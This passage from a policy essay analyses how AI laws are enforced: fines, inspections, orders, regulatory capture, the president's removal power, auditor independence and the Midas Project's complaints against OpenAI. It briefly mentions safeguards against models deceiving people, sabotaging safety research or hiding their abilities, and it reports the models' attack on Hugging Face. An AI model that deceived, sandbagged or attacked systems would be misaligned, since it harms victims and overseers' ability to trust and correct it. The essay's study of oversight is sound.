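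Supporters of these laws have a good answer to complaints about small fines. The American Enterprise Institute argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. A $1 million fine may be enough to make companies publish that evidence, but it is a much weaker reason to follow a safety framework that has become expensive, especially if outsiders cannot see whether they do.

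Illinois has partly addressed this problem by requiring auditors to describe any material departure from the rules. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but negotiators removed it under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois should therefore catch more breaches than New York, even though their maximum fines are the same.

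### Evidence from factories

California's workplace safety regulator chooses some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which allows a fair comparison. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected this way between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent, with no detectable effect on jobs, sales or companies' survival.

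This is strong evidence that inspections can change conduct without ruining businesses. It does not show how much of the improvement came from fear of fines, because inspectors also point out hazards that an employer may have missed. An AI inspector who had seen how several developers protect their models could likewise point out weaknesses that a developer had missed.

A fine can also influence companies other than the one fined. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward, 2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the violation rate across the state fell by about two-thirds. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, presumably because the fine convinced them that the regulator was serious. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

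The leading AI developers follow each other's legal troubles closely, so the first substantial fine on one of them might have a similar effect. But mills regularly measured their discharges and reported the results to regulators, so a mill owner mainly had to guess whether the regulator would punish a violation it could already see. An AI developer can also hope that nobody will notice a violation.

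More inspections do not always improve compliance much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment conducted with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, covering 960 industrial plants. The regulator roughly doubled inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants, which complied only slightly better than the others.

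The extra inspections were poorly targeted because they were random. The regulator normally concentrated on the plants it suspected of the worst pollution, visiting some up to ten times a year. Random visits found fewer extreme violators, the only plants that it penalized severely. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

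An ordinary polluter in Gujarat could therefore receive another inspection without facing a much greater risk of serious punishment. In Becker's terms, extra inspections raise *p*, the chance of a penalty, only if the regulator acts on the results.

There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so a regulator could visit all of them often and follow up the most worrying incidents first. That would be a better use of the AI Office's small staff than checking every company equally. But even frequent inspections might miss what AI agents do between visits. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight does not give regulators the tools to monitor agents effectively and intervene when necessary.

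### Privacy fines on AI companies

European privacy regulators have been fining AI companies for several years, with poor results. Italy's regulator has used both an order and a fine against OpenAI, and the order was much more effective. In March 2023 the regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a way for people to object to their data being used in training, and a check on users' ages.

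Italy's data protection regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, mainly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. It also ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times the company's Italian revenue in the relevant period. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

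The order worked quickly because OpenAI was losing access to Italian users every day. The fine depended on a court accepting the regulator's case, and the regulator lost after more than a year. One dispute cannot show that orders always work better, and a court could have annulled the order too. But by the time the court ruled on the fine, the changes to ChatGPT had been in place for almost three years.

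A fine can do little when a regulator cannot collect it, as the case of Clearview AI shows. The American company gathered billions of photographs from the internet for a face-recognition service. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France had also ordered it to delete people's data or pay €100,000 a day, and in 2023 demanded another €5.2 million because it had not complied.

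These fines come to €95.7 million, and Clearview has reportedly paid none of them. It has no office in the EU and does little business there, so European regulators have few assets to seize and no sales to block. A tribunal overturned Britain's £7.5 million fine in 2023, ruling that the regulator lacked jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025.

The EU has more power over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have many European customers and would lose them if the Commission restricted their models. A developer that only published model weights online, with no European office or paying customers, would be in a position more like Clearview's.

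### What orders add

A corrective order can take away the gain from a breach. Suppose the developer in the first example has to carry out the missing step, at full cost, whenever the regulator catches it. It now gains *G* only if it escapes detection, so the fine deters when

*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

which means that *p* must be greater than *G* / (*G* + *F*).

Adding an order lowers the detection rate needed for the $600 million fine to deter the developer from 33 to 25 percent. The $15 million fine, which could not deter the developer without an order, can now do so if the detection rate is above 93 percent. The $1 million fine requires a rate of 99.5 percent. Orders therefore make small fines more useful, but only when a breach is almost certain to be detected.

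An order also has to arrive in time. If the developer gained the $200 million by reaching customers before a rival, making it run the missing tests six months later would not give the rival those customers. The US Federal Trade Commission obtained a stronger remedy in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo-app company accused of misleading users about face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts and the algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A similar order could force an AI developer to delete a model worth billions of dollars.

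Suspension also puts far more money at stake than most fines. The developer in the example takes in about $55 million a day. If half of that depended on one model, suspending the model would cost the developer more than $200 million in sales within eight days. It would lose less in profit because it would save on computing, but a suspension of a few weeks could still wipe out the gain.

### The enforcement pyramid

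Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* explains how a regulator can combine gentle and severe measures. Persuasion is the base of their enforcement pyramid and should settle most cases. If a company does not cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and, finally, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator moves back down once the company cooperates.

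The pyramid applies the strategy from their pollution game, in which the regulator is flexible while the company complies and strict when it evades the rules. A company has more reason to listen to friendly advice if it knows the regulator can eventually close it down. The paper-mill study fits this idea fairly well, because it suggests that a regulator that never went beyond warnings would achieve little.

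Mid-level sanctions are important because a regulator may not dare to use an extreme one for an ordinary breach. If it could only send a letter or withdraw a model that hospitals and government offices relied on, it would be unlikely to withdraw the model over a late report, and the developer would know that. A moderate fine or a temporary restriction on new customers would be a more believable threat.

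By this standard, the European Commission is well equipped. Its powers range from informal talks to a recall, although the AI Act does not let it prosecute executives. The state laws in California and Illinois let the attorney general seek a civil penalty but not suspend or recall a model, so a developer willing to pay the fine faces few other consequences under those laws.

Gradual escalation suits breaches that a company can correct, such as incomplete records. It would be dangerous if a model was about to help someone release a pathogen, because the damage could happen while the regulator was still sending warnings. In such an emergency, the regulator should start with a suspension and relax it later if the evidence turns out to be weak.

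### When no fine is large enough

Like the *FRONTIER Act*, SB 53 treats damage of more than $1 billion as catastrophic, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). That threshold is a thousand times SB 53's maximum fine. European fines are also tiny compared with the worst possible disasters, since a $600 million penalty is 0.06 percent of $1 trillion in damage.

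The gap matters less when a rule names the precaution a developer must take, because the expected fine only has to exceed what the developer saves by skipping it. But a developer has a financial reason to look for precautions beyond those in the rules only if it expects to bear much of the harm.

Higher fines help only up to a point, because when detection is unlikely, the fine needed to deter a company can exceed everything it owns. The legal scholar John Coffee called this the "deterrence trap" in 1981. If the developer in the example had a 0.5 percent chance of being caught, the fine would have to be more than $40 billion, twice its annual turnover. The regulator would do better to increase the chance of detection or stop the dangerous activity directly.

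Another option is to punish the people responsible. Executives have to serve a prison sentence themselves, whereas their company can pay a fine for them. Since 2002, US law has required chief executives of publicly traded companies to certify their financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. In 2024, after failing to make Clearview comply, the Dutch privacy regulator said it was examining whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

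A similar rule for AI could require an executive to certify that the company had run certain tests and reported all the results. That would be reasonable because the executive can check both facts before signing. But prosecuting a head of safety for an honest misjudgment about a new kind of risk would be a mistake, because careful people might refuse the job and employees might stop writing down their doubts, which would leave investigators with less evidence.

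## Whether overseers can stay independent

A regulator with the power to inspect companies and impose large fines can still decide not to use it. The companies it supervises may have won it over, or the government may want it to leave a particular company alone. A private auditor has an incentive to go easy on a developer because the developer is its customer.

### How an industry wins over its regulator

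The economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation* argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can profit from the government's power to force people to do things. It can ask for a subsidy, limits on new competitors, restrictions on rival products or help in fixing prices.

Stigler thought established companies would often prefer limits on competitors over cash subsidies, because subsidies attract newcomers who want a share. His main example was the US quota on imported oil, which cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices. The oil industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but existing refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every new refiner.

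Voters put up with such schemes because each voter loses little. The oil quota cost each American about $25 a year, too little to make most people study oil policy, while a refiner could gain millions. A small group with a lot at stake also organises more easily. ProMarket (2021) lists what such a group can offer politicians: lobbying, campaign money and jobs after they leave office.

The prospect of a job can influence regulators too. AI companies pay far more than governments and recruit from the same small group of experts, so an official may not want to offend a future employer. A long ban on moving to a supervised company would reduce the temptation, but it would also put off good candidates. An expert who earned $200,000 at the regulator and could earn $800,000 at a developer would give up $1.2 million during a two-year ban. A narrower rule could let officials change jobs but forbid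 them to lobby their old colleagues or work on cases they had handled. That would make recruitment easier, though the hope of a job could still influence officials.

A company can also win a regulator over without offering anything. If officials learn about a model mainly from the people who built it, they may come to see its risks the way the developer does. Boeing's regulator depended on the company's engineers in much the same way. The best protection is other sources of information, such as officials' own tests, outside researchers and the company's employees. Involving public interest groups in enforcement, as tripartism does, would also make it harder for a company to gain influence this way, because it would have more people to win over.

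### Do licences protect large companies?

Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to keep new competitors out. The US airline regulator had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938, and the federal agency that insures bank deposits had cut the rate of new bank openings by 60 percent. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the trains. Serving a second station does not make a truck more dangerous, so the most likely explanation is that the railways wanted protection.

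A sensible safety rule can also hurt small companies unintentionally. The economist Sam Peltzman points out that large companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe more easily than small ones, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2022). He also says the costs of the American banking rules of 2010 led many smaller banks to close or sell up. An AI licence that cost $10 million a year would take 0.05 percent of the revenue of a developer with $20 billion in sales, but 20 percent for a start-up with $50 million.

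This is a good reason to be suspicious when a leading developer asks for licensing, as OpenAI's chief executive did in 2023. But a company can sincerely want a safety rule that also burdens its rivals. Stigler's evidence shows, too, that regulation does not always favour the biggest firms. Under the oil quota, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms had more influence in politics than in the market. Recent AI bills fit that pattern by using size thresholds to exempt small developers from most duties.

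A licensing agency that can refuse a newcomer because the market already has enough developers could easily end up protecting the existing ones. It would have less opportunity to do so if it had to license every developer that passed a published set of tests.

### Suspicion is not proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture too readily. They describe a telecommunications official who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and left for a senior job at a regulated company just over a year later. They say this makes capture plausible but does not prove it. Similarly, if neighbours heard a son arguing with his father days before the father was murdered, the police should question the son, but the argument alone would not justify convicting him.

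Large textile companies stopped asking for changes to a workplace rule on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. The economist Kip Viscusi concluded that they now liked the rule because it kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive because laws are hard to change or because the public supports it. By the same reasoning, a big AI developer's support for a bill does not show that the bill serves the developer.

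Better evidence of capture would be a regulator that repeatedly overruled its own experts in one company's favour, or a rule that burdened rivals without reducing any risk. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, their conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter add that capture varies in degree and kind between regulations and agencies. For example, an agency might be too lenient with AI companies about reporting deadlines but strict about stolen model weights. Abolishing it would also remove the good enforcement.

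Weak oversight can suit an industry even better than a strong regulator it has won over. In 1892 a railway president considered asking Congress to repeal the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first US railway regulator. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised him against it. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, although the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it protected the railways against harsher laws. Carpenter and Moss caution that this was one man's prediction and does not show what the commission did.

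But Olney's reasoning is a good reply to people who oppose an AI regulator because companies might capture it. A voluntary accord could serve AI companies in the same way if it persuaded the public that somebody was already supervising them, and a weak national law could do so if it displaced stricter state laws. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to design a regulator carefully rather than rely on companies' promises.

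### The president's power to dismiss regulators

Congress long tried to protect some US regulators from the White House by limiting the reasons a president could fire their leaders. The Supreme Court's 6–3 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and probably for most similar agencies.

The law allowed a president to remove an FTC commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them that keeping them on would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld the same limit. The Court has now overruled that decision.

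Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion starts from the Constitution, which gives executive power to one elected president. The president cannot enforce every law alone, so other officials do it on the president's behalf. If the president could not dismiss them, voters would not know whom to blame for bad enforcement and could not vote the responsible person out. The opinion adds that agencies protected from the president remain subject to politics, because they tend to become more dependent on Congress.

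This is a serious argument for AI. A regulator that could suspend a model worth billions of dollars, or leave a dangerous one on the market, would hold a lot of power, and the public should have some way to remove people who misuse it. But a presidential election is a clumsy way to remove them. Few people will choose a president because of one decision about one AI company, and a president in a second term can't run again.

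Slaughter argued in an interview that independence lets commissioners decide "on the merits, about the facts" (quoted in Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, called the ruling "grievously wrong". Congress had also limited each party to three of the FTC's five seats, so that no party could run it alone. A president can now get around that rule by dismissing the other party's members and leaving their seats empty, as Trump has done.

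On the same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, in August 2025 over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denied. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the majority relied on the Federal Reserve's unique history and the country's tradition of keeping central banking separate from politics. A governor is entitled to notice of the accusation and a chance to respond before removal. Trump could still try to remove Cook again with a proper procedure.

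A new AI regulator could not easily claim the same exception, because the exception depends on a tradition that goes back to the first national banks, and AI regulation has none. Congress could still argue that an official who controls powerful AI needs as much protection from political pressure as one who sets interest rates.

### What Congress could still promise an AI regulator

The law firm Sidley notes in *The End of the Independent Agency* that agencies keep their powers to write rules, investigate and punish after the ruling, but that the president now controls the people who use those powers. Congress could therefore create a strong federal AI regulator, but it could not protect the regulator's leaders from dismissal.

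| Possible promise | Could Congress make it now? |
| --- | --- |
| Power to investigate, fine and order changes | Yes, if a law grants it |
| Dismissal of the regulator's leaders only for misconduct | No, if they write binding rules or enforce the law |
| Seats for both political parties | Only on paper, because the president could dismiss one party's members |
| Protected leaders for a board that only investigates and reports | Probably, though the Court has not decided |
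| Protected leaders for a body that works for Congress | Probably |
| Protection of ordinary staff from arbitrary dismissal | For now, but the ruling makes this less certain |

The last row matters because an AI regulator would depend on its technical staff. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia University law professor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's language on the president's power over subordinates was "extraordinarily broad". She found it notable that the Court made no exception for the rules that protect many civil servants. The Court did not strike those rules down, but an expert might still hesitate to leave a well-paid job for one that a future president could end for political reasons.

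Congress could still protect fact-finding by separating it from enforcement. A board whose members had secure terms would investigate AI accidents and publish its findings, and an agency under the president would decide on penalties. The president could block a penalty but would find it harder to hide the reasons for it. The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board works this way after chemical accidents, and Sidley thinks its members probably keep their protection from removal. But the dissenting justices listed it among the boards the president could now control, so Congress would be taking a legal risk.

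States are another safeguard, because *Trump v. Slaughter* is about federal officials. The president cannot dismiss California's attorney general or the head of New York's new AI office. A federal law that displaced state AI laws would remove one of the few checks the White House does not control.

The ruling has a limited effect on the bills now in Congress, because most of them give the main powers to existing departments and agencies whose leaders the president could already dismiss. These regulators would not have been independent of the government even without the ruling. But Congress can no longer solve that problem by giving the same powers to a commission whose members are protected from dismissal.

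Companies may also find it harder to predict what a federal regulator will require. In *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), Gibson Dunn expects policy to change more sharply from one president to the next. A developer that disliked a safety requirement might then delay an expensive change, hoping the next president would drop the requirement.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

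People who oppose a powerful AI regulator often fear that the government would use it to punish companies for reasons other than unsafe products. The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic is the best-known example of what they fear. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

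In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

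The government argues that a supplier could change how a system behaves after delivery, which is a reasonable worry for an army. But other AI developers can also influence their models, so this worry alone does not explain why the Pentagon singled out a company that had just refused its terms. At least one judge, in the California ruling, thought the real motive was punishment.

The Pentagon acted as a customer with special powers, but a safety regulator could misuse its powers in a similar way. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, for example, a president who disliked a developer could press the Secretary of Commerce to suspend its model as a catastrophic risk, or to overlook such a risk at a friendlier company. The bill's time limits and the developer's right to go to court reduce this danger. Publishing the technical evidence, except for details that would help an attacker, would make a false finding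 harder to defend.

Court review protects a company from unfair punishment much better than it protects the public from favouritism. A developer whose model is suspended will sue at once. If the secretary quietly decides not to suspend a dangerous model, there may be no order to challenge, and nobody outside the government may know about the decision.

### Does formal independence change decisions?

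*The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Edwards and Waverman, 2006) found that a regulator's independence from the government can affect its decisions when the government has a stake in them. The study covered telephone regulators in 15 European Union countries from 1997 to 2003. New telephone companies had to pay the old national company to connect calls to its customers, and regulators influenced the price. A government that still owned part of the old company would gain from a high price.

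The researchers gave each regulator a score based on 12 legal features, such as fixed terms for its leaders and control over its own staff and budget. Where the regulator had an average score, a fully state-owned company received about 0.38 eurocents a minute more than it would have under private ownership. One additional feature reduced that advantage by 0.34 eurocents, almost all of it. Where the government had sold its whole stake, the regulator's independence had no detectable effect on the price.

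Countries chose their own laws, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. Edwards and Waverman used a statistical method to reduce this problem and got similar findings, but an earlier and much smaller study had found no effect of independence. The study also covers only one price in one industry. Its most useful lesson for AI is that independence from the government is likely to matter most where the government has something to gain from a particular company, for example because its army relies on the company's models or because it wants a national champion.

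The EU AI Office is partly independent. It is part of the European Commission, so it lacks the legal separation that the EU requires of national privacy regulators. EU treaties forbid members of the Commission from taking instructions from any government, which should help the office resist pressure from the French or German government on behalf of a local developer. But the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States and promotes Europe's AI industry, so it might hesitate to fine an American developer during trade talks, or go easy on a European one.

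The AI Office's Scientific Panel offers some protection because it can warn of a dangerous model even when this is inconvenient for the Commission, but it cannot impose fines or order recalls. Moving the office's powers to a separate agency would give more protection, though it would take time and might disrupt an already short-staffed office.

### Auditors chosen by the companies they check

Private auditors face pressure from their customers even if no official interferes. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that measured the effect of this pressure and tested a remedy. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator, which also took part in the inspection experiment that some of them reported in 2018.

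Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for an inaccurate report, and could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

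The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of a proper audit and left a modest profit.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
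- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers repeated readings at some plants in both groups to see how honest the auditors had been.

| Result | Old system | New system |
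| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit readings of airborne particles that were just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the repeat checks found that 59 percent did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring better auditors.

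About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system influence the result. Capping the top 1 percent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

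The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This was because the regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was only slightly over. Honest audits gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on them.

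The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade over time, for instance if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

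### Could AI auditors work this way?

Under the White House accord, as under Gujarat's old system, companies choose and pay their own auditors. The auditor licences in the *FRONTIER Act* are a sensible addition, but Gujarat's auditors also needed a certificate, and the threat of losing it did not keep them honest. California bans payment that depends on the audit's result, but auditors still have a reason to please the company, because they want it to hire them again next year.

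A simple calculation shows why that hope is so hard to overcome when auditors have few clients. Suppose an auditor has *n* equally valuable clients. An honest report about a serious fault would lose it one client. A false report would lose it all *n* clients if a repeat check exposed it, which happens with probability *q*. Honesty is the better business decision when

*q* × *n* > 1

An auditor with 15 clients has reason to be honest if the chance that a false report is exposed is above 7 percent, but with only two clients, that chance must be above 50 percent. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so their auditors are likely to have few clients. If someone other than the developer assigns the auditor, the auditor no longer loses a client by reporting honestly. Even a small chance of exposure then gives it reason to tell the truth, unless the developer offers a bribe.

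A regulator could collect a fee from every large developer, pay all the auditors from the pooled fees, and choose each developer's auditor by lottery from the qualified firms. Assignments would need to last longer than a year, because learning how a developer works takes time. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about financial auditors. The lottery would also have to exclude any firm with ties to the developer, which might leave very few eligible firms.

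Repeat checks would work well for some parts of an AI audit. If the developer kept a copy of the exact model the auditor tested, a second team could rerun a fifth of the tests and compare the results. Judgments about a company's safety culture or the quality of its decisions are harder to repeat, because two careful auditors may disagree. A bonus for matching the second team on these judgments would encourage auditors to give the answer they expected from that team. It would be better to pay bonuses only for results that others can reproduce.

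*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several rules that would help even if developers continued to choose their auditors. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to developers. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between industry and audit jobs. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain business from compulsory audits, so they deserve credit for wanting strict rules for auditors.

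These measures would deal with the most obvious conflicts, but disclosure on its own is weak. A reader who learns that an auditor gets 60 percent of its income from one developer has reason to doubt the report but can't tell from that whether it is wrong, which repeat checks can show.

### Who supervises the auditors?

*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States. The board is a private non-profit that decides who may audit companies listed on the stock market, investigates auditors and fines those that break the rules. Congress created it through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, in response to the collapse of the energy company Enron the year before. Enron had hidden much of its debt, and its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts while selling it consulting services.

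The act and later rules also restricted the other services that accountants could sell to companies they audited. An AI law could easily do the same by forbidding an auditor to advise a developer on safety controls it would later assess. But companies still choose and pay their own accountants. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of auditors hired by the companies they examined.

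In the AI version of the board, the government would approve the standards and the board could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would protect auditors from pressure by developers, because an auditor that lost a client for being honest could at least expect competing auditors to face the same standards. It would offer less protection from the White House. The SEC appoints the accounting board's members, and in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that had made them hard to dismiss. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss the SEC's members at will, and so put pressure on the accounting board through them.

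A purely private accreditation body would be harder for the president to influence, but it could not fine anyone or demand documents. Its approval would matter only if insurers, large customers or a state law required it. Developers would probably be among its main funders, so it would need rules about its own funding as strict as those it imposed on auditors.

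## Whether civil society should be able to sue

If campaign groups, consumer organisations and unions could sue AI companies themselves, they could act when officials choose not to. How much they could achieve depends on which of four rights the law gives them.

| Right | What the person or group must show | What it can lead to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complain to a regulator | Some reason to think a company broke the law | An investigation, if the regulator chooses to open one |
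| Make the regulator answer | That it ignored a complaint or wrongly rejected it | A decision that a court can review |
| Sue over one's own injury | Harm that the company caused | Compensation, and sometimes an order to change |
| Sue in the public interest | A breach of the law, but no injury of one's own | An order to comply, and in some systems a penalty |

Most AI laws give outsiders only the right to complain. Under California's SB 53, which makes large developers follow their own safety frameworks, only the attorney general can seek penalties. The public cannot sue, though whistleblowers can if a company violates their rights, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

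### The Midas Project's complaint

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) gives both sides of the dispute.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity, although the *GPT-5.3-Codex* report says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

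OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. But OpenAI had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped public benchmarks for working independently. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found nothing ambiguous in them.

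OpenAI may have been right. A judge could have settled the question by comparing the framework with the test records, but the Midas Project had no clear way to bring it to court. It could not demand the records, ask for a fine or make the attorney general reach a decision. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account, Gallagher complains that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model's release.

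California's unfair-competition law might offer a way round this. It lets private parties ask a court to stop a business practice that breaks another law, but only if they have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that a doctors' association could meet this condition because its staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. A watchdog that had taken staff off other work to deal with a developer's breach could try the same argument, but it is untested for SB 53, and at best the watchdog would win an order rather than a penalty.

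The Midas Project made a simpler accusation in September. OpenAI had published a new framework in May, promising to rate each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released GPT-5.6, in a preview and a full version, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these ratings. OpenAI said that it had assessed the models under its older framework and was confident it had complied. The Midas Project replied that the older framework does not cover loss of control.

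This claim is much easier to check than the February one, because anyone can look for the ratings. Three releases that each lacked four ratings would amount to 12 omissions. A court that counted each omission separately could fine OpenAI up to $12 million, but only if the attorney general brought the case.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over its models' attack on Hugging Face in July. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction,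 Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, so the case may never settle whether OpenAI broke SB 53 in February.

### Why future risks fit badly in federal court

Even if Congress let the Midas Project sue, a federal court might dismiss the case for lack of standing. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy.

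The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had wrongly marked people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Of the 8,185 people the lawsuit covered, TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 to businesses, and the Court let those people claim damages for the company's careless procedures. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but nobody outside the company had seen it. By five votes to four, the Court held that they could not claim damages, even though Congress had given them a right to sue. It reasoned that they had suffered no concrete harm, just as a defamatory letter harms nobody while it stays in a desk drawer.

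The Court added that a substantial and imminent risk of future harm can justify an order to prevent the harm but cannot, on its own, justify damages.

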